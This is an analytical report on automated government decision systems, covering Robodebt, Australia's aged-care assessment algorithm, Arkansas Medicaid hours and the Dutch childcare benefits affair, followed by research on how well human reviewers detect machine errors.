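The averaging rule was already producing false debts before the automated online system went live in July 2016. In the programme's first year, officials carried out the reviews themselves, under instructions that relied on averaging far more than before. The software then made it possible to apply the rule to many more people.

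### What officials saw

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, objected during that first year. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). She then took her concerns to her assistant director and director. In January 2017 the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, emailed staff to assure them that nothing had changed in how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor knew this was wrong and replied that Campbell was being misled. She met senior officials, who told her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced nothing would change (The Canberra Times).

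Luke Baker, who reviewed decisions that people had challenged, told the Royal Commission that he used to receive an explanation of each debt from the team that had raised it. Under Robodebt the explanation was missing, and the department did not train its staff to review averaged debts. When staff raised concerns, managers replied that the system was "working as intended". A customer service worker with more than 20 years' experience received a formal caution after she reported that the debts might be wrong, and managers barred her from serving people with debt problems. Bannister describes both accounts in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. Taren Preston, a social worker, testified that her caseload had doubled and that senior staff responded to her concerns with "so sad, too bad" (The QLDR, *‘So sad, too bad’ response to robodebt impacts*).

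The Commission warned against assuming that these witnesses spoke for all staff. Most of them were recalling events several years later, when the scheme was known to be unlawful, and hindsight may have sharpened their memories. Taylor's emails are stronger evidence because she wrote them at the time. They show that at least one front-line officer understood the error and explained it to people who could have acted, but not how many of her colleagues trusted the averaged figures.

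Officials in head office had objected even earlier. In November 2014 David Mason, a policy manager at the Department of Social Services, called the proposal "flawed" because the law requires income to be assessed for each fortnight. The department's lawyers gave similar advice. The Department of Human Services then removed the references to averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet. That proposal stated that there would be no change in how income was assessed.

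The two compliance officials who developed the idea were not lawyers, and they believed that an existing section of the Social Security Act allowed the averaging. The Royal Commission called this a complete misunderstanding, since the section permits averaging only in specific circumstances. Colorado's programmers had misread benefits law in much the same way. The Australian officials were doing legal work without legal training, so they had not lost a skill to automation. Meanwhile, people with legal training were telling their department that the proposal was inconsistent with the law.

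### Why correction took more than four years

Several outside bodies could have stopped Robodebt. In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The Department of Human Services did not appeal. It carried out the tribunal's orders in individual cases but otherwise ignored its rulings on averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with averaged debts could not easily learn of them.

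The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, was examining the scheme at the same time. The Department of Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice from him, then gave him a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In his April 2017 report, he accepted that the debts the system raised were accurate on the information available, and ministers cited the report for years afterwards. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that one official engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading Social Services officials while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. The Commission cleared four others of corruption.

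After heavy criticism in early 2017, the government required a manual step before the system could average anyone's income. This should have helped if the lack of human involvement had been the main problem. Yet in the financial years from 2017/18 to 2019/20, the department still used averaging in between 52 and 66 percent of the debts it calculated. An official was now involved before a debt was raised, but under the instructions, an average still counted as proof.

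Two women, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped relying on it. This was nearly four years after Taylor's first warnings and about five years after the lawyers' advice. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

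Robodebt also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion over eight years. It saved an estimated A$406 million and spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up, a net loss of A$565 million. Part of the cost was for staff the government had expected to do without, because the online service worked so badly that the department had to bring in many short-term and agency workers to answer people's questions.

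### Expertise without authority

Robodebt does not fit the claim that errors go uncaught because officials have lost the skill to notice them. Taylor had the expertise and found evidence that debts did not exist, but she lacked the authority to act on it. Review officers such as Baker also lacked information, because nobody explained the debts to them. Other staff could not override automated processes, as a Senate committee's report, reproduced in barnoldlaw (2022), shows through the case of a disability pensioner with a brain injury.

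In the four years that Robodebt ran, errors persisted while the expertise was still there. Deskilling is a plausible prediction about a longer-running scheme, given what happened at the accounting firm. The best-documented warnings about Robodebt came from people who had learned the job under the old system. Taylor knew that an averaged figure was unreliable partly because checking discrepancies had been her work. An agency worker who joined in 2018 to answer calls had no such experience. If the scheme had lasted for twenty years, there might have been nobody like Taylor left to object.

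The three cases call for different remedies. Indiana's applicants needed somebody who knew their file. Before Michigan accused claimants of fraud, an official needed to find out when they had worked. Australian officials needed managers who would act on warnings. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends consulting front-line staff when designing new programmes, giving them better ways to report problems, and having senior executives spend time in front-line jobs. It also recommends publishing the rules that automated systems apply, so that independent experts can examine them.

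Authority over individual cases would not have been enough to stop Robodebt. Even if Taylor could have cancelled every false debt that reached her desk, the department would still have sent out 20,000 letters a week. The tribunal did have the power to set debts aside, but the department kept averaging incomes. Correcting a wrong rule takes someone who can change it, and the people with that power had promised the government billions of dollars in savings.

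## Removing the power to override: Australia, Arkansas and the Netherlands

Colleen Taylor could explain why an averaged debt was false, but she had no power to stop it. Since 1 November 2025, the people who assess older Australians for home care have worked under a similar limit, now set by law. They interview each person and record their findings, then an algorithm calculates a funding level that the assessors may not change. Arkansas took a comparable decision away from its nurses in 2016. Dutch benefits officials believed for years that the law gave them no room for leniency, with disastrous results for tens of thousands of parents.

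### How the Australian tool sets a funding level

Support at Home is the Australian government's programme that subsidises care for older people living in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant using the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated tests, for example of memory, mobility and depression. An "assessment delegate" then checks the record and formally makes the decision. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, assessments can take up to three hours for people with complex needs, and assessors conduct about 24 percent of assessments by phone.

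The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes the algorithm in internal documents released under freedom of information law. The calculation starts with what the person can and cannot do, then considers how well her existing help meets those needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her care more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and support. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two steps, but not the regression equations that make up the third. Analysts normally estimate such equations from data, so the tool appears to combine written rules with a simple learned model, although the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the whole algorithm rules-based.

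Assessors can also type notes into free-text boxes, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the notes still matter because they help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known. A note that a man leaves his walking frame by the bed every night may therefore improve his support plan, but it cannot increase the amount of care he gets unless one of the fixed questions captures the same problem.

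According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the algorithm is based on experts' earlier estimates of how much support people would need, given their answers to the assessments. The article objects that experts can disagree about this, and that no study has examined how well the algorithm's results predict the services people receive or how they fare afterwards. An algorithm that matched the experts' estimates perfectly would still repeat any mistakes in them.

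### From a trial to a binding result

Work on the tool began in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practised on actors playing older people. The assessors could still override the result. A three-month national trial followed in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments, mainly to give the department data for building the classification system.

The department asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review these data independently, and the reviewers found gaps. Fewer than 3 percent of participants had completed the incontinence scales or the depression scale, probably because the rest did not meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors had also made very little use of the memory and thinking tests until the department reminded them halfway through. The data therefore contained less information about dementia than the total of 22,002 suggests.

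Taylor Fry assessed whether the data were fit for building a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. It did not review the modelling, and it said it was out of scope to judge whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker". It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding, and urged the department not to rely on Taylor Fry's opinion alone.

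The government nevertheless removed that role. Officials told the Senate hearing that it had decided this in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. When senators asked who had made the decision, the officials would say only that it was "made by government". Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that assessors were to have an override under early guidance.

Liao also reports evidence from another Senate hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The department has since pointed to the trial of the questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm. Both accounts can be true, because having a lot of data on how people answered is different from testing what happens when assessors have to accept the result.

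### What assessors may still change

The department published its new instructions just before the change took effect. An assessor may override the algorithm to recommend a short-term service, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care, or to recommend residential care. An assessor who recommends ongoing home support has to accept the level the algorithm gives. The instructions specifically rule out moving someone from level 3 to level 4. There is no exception for First Nations people, although assessors can choose tests designed for them.

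The override button remained in the software, but anyone who used it had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise departures from the guidance with the assessment organisations when managing their contracts. Because assessors lost their authority through legal rules and contracts, the government could restore it without rebuilding the tool.

At the April hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessment delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, replied that the delegate checks that the answers describe the person accurately. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, had made a similar point in February, saying that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*).

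This check can catch some errors. If somebody has wrongly recorded that the woman with arthritis can dress herself, the delegate can send the assessment back. But if every answer is right and the level is still too low for her, the delegate has nothing to correct. The department could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged a result.

Like the staff at the Wisconsin child welfare agency, assessors who cannot change the result may be tempted to change the answers. It is not known whether Australian assessors do this. If they do, the department's records will understate how often they disagree with the algorithm.

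### The department's case for consistency

Greg Pugh, a senior official at the department, told the hearing that "the old system wasn't working". People with similar clinical needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved 20 to 25 percent of home care packages at the highest of the four old levels, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 percent. Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

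The regional gap is large, but older people in one region may really be frailer than those in another, so it is weaker evidence than the differences between American asylum judges with randomly assigned cases. The money could also have gone unspent for several reasons, such as people being unable to find a care worker. Still, differences in need are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 25 and 60 percent, and an older person who was assigned a strict assessor under the old system had good reason to want a common standard.

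The algorithm gives people with the same answers the same level, but two assessors might still record different answers for the same person. Pugh acknowledged that the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it". Some of the old inconsistency may therefore have moved from the decision to the questionnaire, where it is harder to see.

Open Forum adds that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. How badly they compound depends on the kind of error. Suppose an algorithm adds up 11 scores, each with a random error that has a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of √11, or about 3.3 points. That could still push a person over a threshold. But if every score is one point too low, the total is 11 points too low. Open Forum's more serious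 concern is this second kind of error. It suggests that the algorithm may systematically give people less than experts would, particularly those with cognitive, safety or complex care needs.

### What the reviews can and cannot show

Older people can ask the department to review a decision within 28 days. They made 170 requests in the whole of 2024–25, under the old arrangements, and 989 between November 2025 and early June 2026. The department had finished 606 of these reviews by then, and Liao gives their outcomes.

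| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

The department changed 22 percent of the decisions in finished cases. Of the 224 cases in which it clearly affirmed or changed the decision, it changed 59 percent. Officials gave the April hearing an earlier count of 24 changes in 181 finished reviews, or 13 percent. Defenders and critics of the tool could each cite the figure that best supports their view.

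None of these figures is the tool's error rate. People who ask for a review mostly believe they have received too little, so overly generous results are rarely challenged. They also need to know about the deadline and have the energy or help to meet it, so a person with dementia who lives alone may never complain about a bad result. The rise in requests does not measure errors either, because some of it may come from publicity and some from cases that an assessor would previously have corrected without a formal review.

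An affirmed decision is also weaker evidence than it seems. According to the department's instructions, the Rules do not allow anyone to approve an ongoing level different from the algorithm's. If the same Rules bind the reviewers, as seems likely, they can correct a wrong answer on the questionnaire but must affirm any level that follows from correct answers, even if it is unsuitable.

Complaints can identify a type of error without showing how common it is. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has given the government more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients get more funding, so their selection is unlikely to be neutral. One error is better established, because the government acted on it. The tool repeatedly failed to recognise how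 urgent motor neurone disease cases were, and on 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. The disease can take away a person's ability to walk, swallow and breathe within a few years, and an experienced assessor would know that someone who can manage today may be unable to in three months.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an inquiry in April 2026. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. The Ombudsman's report appeared on 26 October. Its main finding, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged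 it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how answers produced results. The department had also failed to comply with two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and having a body to audit them.

The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official discussing one of those recommendations had written that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be right, because a regression equation is easy to inspect, but only for people who have been given it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a person's result.

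The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or estimate how many people had received a wrong one. The investigation therefore supports the conclusion that the department removed a safeguard without good enough evidence, but not that human assessors would have done better. The Ombudsman disputed the evidence the department did have, pointing out that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

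The Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

### Two ways of giving authority back

Parliament was already divided over how much authority to restore. In mid-2026 the Senate passed a bill sponsored by the conservative Coalition, the Greens and Pocock. Only the governing Labor party opposed it. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a reassessment.

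As Aged Care Insite describes it, this override would correct results that are too low but leave those that are too high. That suits older people and their families, but an agency with a fixed budget would have to find the extra money or make others wait longer.

Rae objected on these grounds. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports his claim that the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times, and calls it unsubstantiated. Costs that high are plausible only if assessors would raise funding for a great many people. Yet Rae also said the tool failed to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". He could hold both views if he expected assessors to be too generous, as the department believed they had been under the old system. Neither side can show who is right without a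 study comparing assessors' judgments with what people turn out to need.

The government preferred to have delegates refer results they think are wrong to the System Governor, a role held by the department's secretary, who could then use discretion. This route is for exceptional circumstances and is due to open in January 2027. It should produce more consistent decisions than thousands of assessors acting separately, and it costs less if few cases qualify. But it moves the decision from someone who has talked to the older person to someone who has only read the file, and delegates short of time may not refer a case if the result is only somewhat wrong.

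In late October the Ombudsman reported that assessors still had no authority to replace a result, so the Senate's bill had not changed the law by then. A month later a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) says the committee also wanted a review of what older people pay towards their care. The government has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027.

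The committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care, but the tool cannot be the only cause. The Audit Office found that about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, the month before assessors lost their override, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. An override would not help people still waiting to be assessed. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, co-payments and rising prices.

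Disability support in Australia may face the same dispute. Davy reports that the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) is moving towards computer-guided tools that would generate a person's budget after an assessment of the support they need. As in aged care, much will depend on whether officials are allowed to change a budget they think is wrong.

### Arkansas: errors that came out in court

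Nurses in Arkansas used to visit people with disabilities who received home care through Medicaid, and set each person's weekly hours of care by professional judgment. In 2016 the state kept the visits but gave the decision to an algorithm. The nurse asked a long list of questions, and the software used some of the answers to sort the person into a group with a fixed number of hours. Some people gained hours and others lost many. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

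The nurses could not explain such cuts because they did not know how the calculation worked. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several patients, which forced the state and its suppliers to explain the software in detail. The lawsuit revealed two mistakes by the company that installed the algorithm. It had used a version that ignored problems related to diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

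In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that barred the state from using the method on the patients who had sued. A judge struck the method down in 2018 because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The courts did not decide whether an algorithm or a nurse sets hours more accurately.

An override would have helped people like Dobbs individually, but a single override would not have revealed the coding mistakes, since a nurse assessing a patient cannot see that the program treats cerebral palsy incorrectly. If nurses across the state had kept adding hours for patients with the same diagnosis, and those overrides had been recorded, the state might have noticed the pattern and known where to look. By removing the override, the state lost this information, and it took a lawsuit to find the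 errors. Australia took a similar risk, because if assessors may not record that they disagree with a level, the department has to learn about problems such as the one with motor neurone disease mainly from complaints.

### The Netherlands: no room for hardship

The Dutch childcare-benefits affair involved both a harsh rule and a learned model. The tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves, and for years the authority held that those who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing.

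Suppose a couple's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 percent, or €9,000. They can prove costs of only €9,700 because a few receipts are missing. A proportionate rule would give them 90 percent of €9,700, or €8,730, and they would repay €270. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they would have to repay the full €9,000. In the actual cases, many parents had to repay several years of benefit, and lost their savings, homes or jobs.

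The general law on such benefits had no hardship clause, a provision that lets officials depart from a rule when its effects would be grossly unfair. An official who saw that €9,000 was an absurd penalty for €300 of missing receipts had no obvious legal way to reduce it. But the all-or-nothing rule was only one possible interpretation of the law. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it until October 2019, when it decided that the authority could take account of what parents had actually paid. Parliament added a hardship clause in 2020.

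The officials' lack of authority was therefore partly a belief about the law, and they had good reason to hold it while the courts agreed. Australian assessors have less room to read the Rules differently, because the department has told them explicitly that they do not permit another level.

The authority also used a learned model to select applications for checking. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand, without being told why the model had picked them. One of the factors that raised the score was not having Dutch nationality. If the officials had known this, they could have objected to it, or at least discounted the score. Because they knew only that a file was high-risk, they might well have searched it for a fault, and under the all-or-nothing rule a small fault was enough.

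The Dutch tax authority also had expert advice. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, advised that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents whose benefits it had stopped, and that it should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed lawmakers, ministers and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

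### A skill that no longer changes the result

Australian assessors evidently still judge for themselves what people need. According to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), they complain that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, and they would be unlikely to feel this if they had stopped forming their own opinions. So taking away authority leaves expertise intact in the short run. Nobody seems to have measured the longer-run effect in any of the three countries, so it can only be inferred.

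Some parts of the work should maintain an assessor's skills. She still meets people, asks about falls and forgotten meals, and decides how to record the answers. She also writes the support plan, which makes her consider what a given amount of money can buy, so she will notice if it does not cover a daily shower for someone who needs one.

The assessor no longer practises deciding how much support a person should have. Bainbridge argued that practical knowledge develops through use and feedback, but the only feedback the assessor now gets on this judgment is the level the algorithm produces once she has entered the answers, which she has to accept. She may gradually learn to predict the algorithm instead of judging the need, until "a level 4 person" simply means someone the algorithm puts at level 4. An experienced assessor can compare this with how she used to decide, but one who started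 after November 2025 cannot, and may learn from colleagues mainly which answers raise the score.

If this happens, restoring the override will achieve less the longer the government waits, because assessors would regain the authority to disagree with the algorithm after learning from it what a correct level is. If the department wanted fresh expert estimates to update the algorithm, it would need experts who had not learned their standards from the old version. Much of this probably won't happen among experienced staff in the fourteen months between the removal of the override and the planned opening of the new route.

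The effect would be fairly easy to test. Assessors could record the level they think is right before running the algorithm, and a panel of experienced clinicians could judge the same cases independently. If assessors hired since November 2025 came as close to the panel as equally experienced assessors had before the change, losing authority would have done little harm to their skill. The department would need to start soon, because it cannot later collect the judgments its assessors would have made in 2025.

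## Whether human reviewers notice machine errors

Where officials do have the power to override a program, the number of its errors that get past them is

uncaught errors = N·e·(1 − d).

The detection rate is the share of the machine's errors that reviewers notice and correct. Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a year with software that gets 4 percent of them wrong, which is 400 errors. If reviewers catch 60 percent of these, 160 go uncorrected. If the detection rate falls to 20 percent, 320 go uncorrected, although the software is no worse than before.

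Better software can make up for worse reviewers. If a new version is wrong in 1 percent of 10,000 cases, it makes 100 errors, and reviewers who catch 20 percent of them miss 80. That is half as many as the better reviewers missed with the old version. An agency could reasonably accept this trade as long as the software stays that accurate.

But when a machine makes fewer errors, reviewers also have fewer to learn from. Bainbridge saw a version of this problem in automated plants. If ten reviewers share the 10,000 decisions, each meets 40 errors a year at the old error rate and ten at the new one. A reviewer who catches a fifth of those ten notices only two a year. If a change in the law or a faulty update then pushes the error rate back to 4 percent, and reviewers still catch only a fifth, the agency will miss 320 errors a year, compared with 160 before.

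The formula uses averages, but errors in rule-based systems tend to come in batches. Suppose a single wrong rule causes all 400 errors. Even if a reviewer has only a 1 percent chance of recognising the fault in each case, the chance that somebody recognises it is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98 percent. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the cases as independent, and colleagues who learned from the same manual will tend to miss the same things. A reviewer who recognises the fault also has to get the rule changed, which Colleen Taylor could not do.

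### Why override rates are hard to interpret

Agencies seldom know their detection rate, because they would have to know the right answer in every case. They can more easily count how often staff override the machine. If f is the share of correct results that reviewers override by mistake, then

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f.

A low override rate can mean that the software is good or that the staff defer to it. For example, reviewers at each of two agencies might override 1 percent of results and never override a correct one. If the software at the first agency is wrong in 1 percent of cases, its reviewers catch every error. If the software at the second is wrong in 10 percent of cases, its reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors and miss 900 in every 10,000 decisions.

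A high override rate is also hard to interpret. Reviewers who overrode a fifth of all results at random would catch a fifth of the errors, but would also overturn a fifth of the correct results. Reviewers are noticing errors only if they override a larger share of wrong results (d) than of correct ones (f).

Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021), in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, list AI tools used in Polish job centres, the Spanish police and Belgian child protection, among others. How often staff in these services override the tools would not show whether they notice errors unless somebody had also established which results were wrong. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what advice people receive.

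### Police officers and recruiters

In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen presented 124 Dutch police officers with up to three fictional crimes: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, the officers chose which of two locations to go to to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand about which location they would normally favour. For the cash-machine robbery, it was the one near the highway, because such robbers almost always escape in fast cars. The researchers randomised whether the AI recommended the expected location or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

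The officers' trust in the advice averaged about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when it matched their professional judgment, and 4.9 when it did not. Giving a reason for the advice made no statistically clear difference to their trust. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would follow the advice by about a quarter, though this result was only just statistically significant. Selten and colleagues conclude that automation bias appears to be less of a risk in front-line work than many fear.

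This is reassuring when the officers' first judgment is right. But if an official and a machine make the same mistake, the official has one less reason to check. Michigan staff who thought it acceptable to average a claimant's quarterly wages would have had no reason to question a computer that did so. The experiment also had no correct answer, because there was no real outcome against which to judge the officers' decisions. It measured whether officers trusted advice that fitted their intuition, which is related to noticing errors but different from it.

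Prejudice can have a similar effect. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They showed no automation bias, giving an algorithm's prediction no more weight than a human expert's. But in the second experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Researchers call this selective adherence. It makes reviewers less likely to catch errors that harm people they already expect to do badly.

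The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would resist an AI that they knew to be discriminatory. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a job or a loan. The participants were not officials, but their task was close to much official work.

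About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which gave discriminatory advice, as the fair AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55 percent of the time. But the advice still influenced them. People who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI.

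The professionals had a reason to follow the AI's advice. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever one they had. The generic AI's advice was wrong only in being unfair, and their pay did not depend on fairness. In later interviews, 13 of the professionals discussed how they would handle such conflicts at work. They saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. An official who must meet a target for completed cases is in a similar position.

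The Joint Research Centre's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an American experiment that supports this conclusion. In it, 528 people screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI advice, and they reproduced the advice's racial bias even when that bias was moderate.

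### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, dealt with real machine errors without knowing it. They answer a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more out of 20, it labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

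A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the tool calculated some scores from false information. Most of these scores were still close to the correct ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

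The workers clearly used the tool. Among reports whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share they investigated rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent afterwards. But they overrode 34 percent of the tool's mandatory labels by not investigating the report. They overrode wrong labels more often than correct ones, since the rate was 43 percent for labels caused only by the fault and must therefore have been below 34 percent for the rest. Even so, they investigated 57 percent of the wrongly labelled families.

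The workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and only around 30 percent of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of them led the county to open a case, compared with 15 percent for the other reports in that range. When the score was too high, the workers showed no such clear pattern except at the top of the scale.

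This may be because a worker has more to fear from ignoring a child in danger than from sending an investigator to a family that does not need one. Judges in Maryland erred in the opposite direction, according to a study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. When sentencing recommendations contained human errors, the judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offenders. How well officials catch a machine's errors may therefore depend on the direction of the error.

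The Allegheny result is encouraging, but workers who paid little attention to the score could have produced much the same pattern. The phone call and the family's records contain much of the information that goes into a correct score, so anyone judging from them would tend to agree with it. The workers may have noticed that a child was in danger without noticing that the score was wrong. This protects the child just as well, but it does not get the software repaired. The tool did not display the data behind a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had shown them this data. They also see a risk that workers would have trusted the displayed data and stopped looking at the original records.

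The researchers attribute the workers' success partly to information, since the workers had heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still had the correct history. The other likely reason is experience, because these workers had learned to decide before the tool existed. The most important question for the claim about deskilling is whether people who joined later would do as well. The Allegheny study did not compare the two groups, so this can't be determined from its data.

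There are also errors that no reviewer on such a hotline could catch. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, whose answers somebody could in principle find out, from prognostic tasks, which concern the future. Judging whether the woman with arthritis can dress herself is diagnostic. Predicting whether a child will have to leave home within two years is prognostic, and a high-risk score isn't wrong just because the child stays. A reviewer can find a false input or a faulty calculation, but can't tell from one case whether the prediction was good.

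Most research on automation bias concerns diagnostic tasks, such as flying an aircraft or reading a scan. In prognostic tasks, researchers have more often found algorithm aversion, where people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it predicts better than they do. It is therefore risky to apply findings from hospitals to a service that predicts unemployment or neglect. Those findings apply better to checks on what a person can do or has earned.

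### Whether experience helps

Experimenters can test expertise more directly in radiology, because they can choose scans with known answers and recruit doctors with different amounts of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

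| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. If reviewers at the benefits agency with 400 machine errors caught them at the same rates, inexperienced reviewers would miss about 321 and very experienced ones about 218. Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time in these cases, so an agency that kept all its experts would still miss many errors.

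The three groups performed almost equally when the software's suggestion was right. An agency that tested its staff only on cases the software got right would conclude that its newcomers were as good as its veterans, and might see no reason to keep paying the veterans.

The percentages may not carry over to ordinary work. Three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, whereas a tool in use would normally make far fewer mistakes. Reviewers who rarely meet an error may become less watchful, which would lower the detection rate. But doctors may take more care with a real patient than in an experiment. The table also does not show how the radiologists rated the same images without suggestions.

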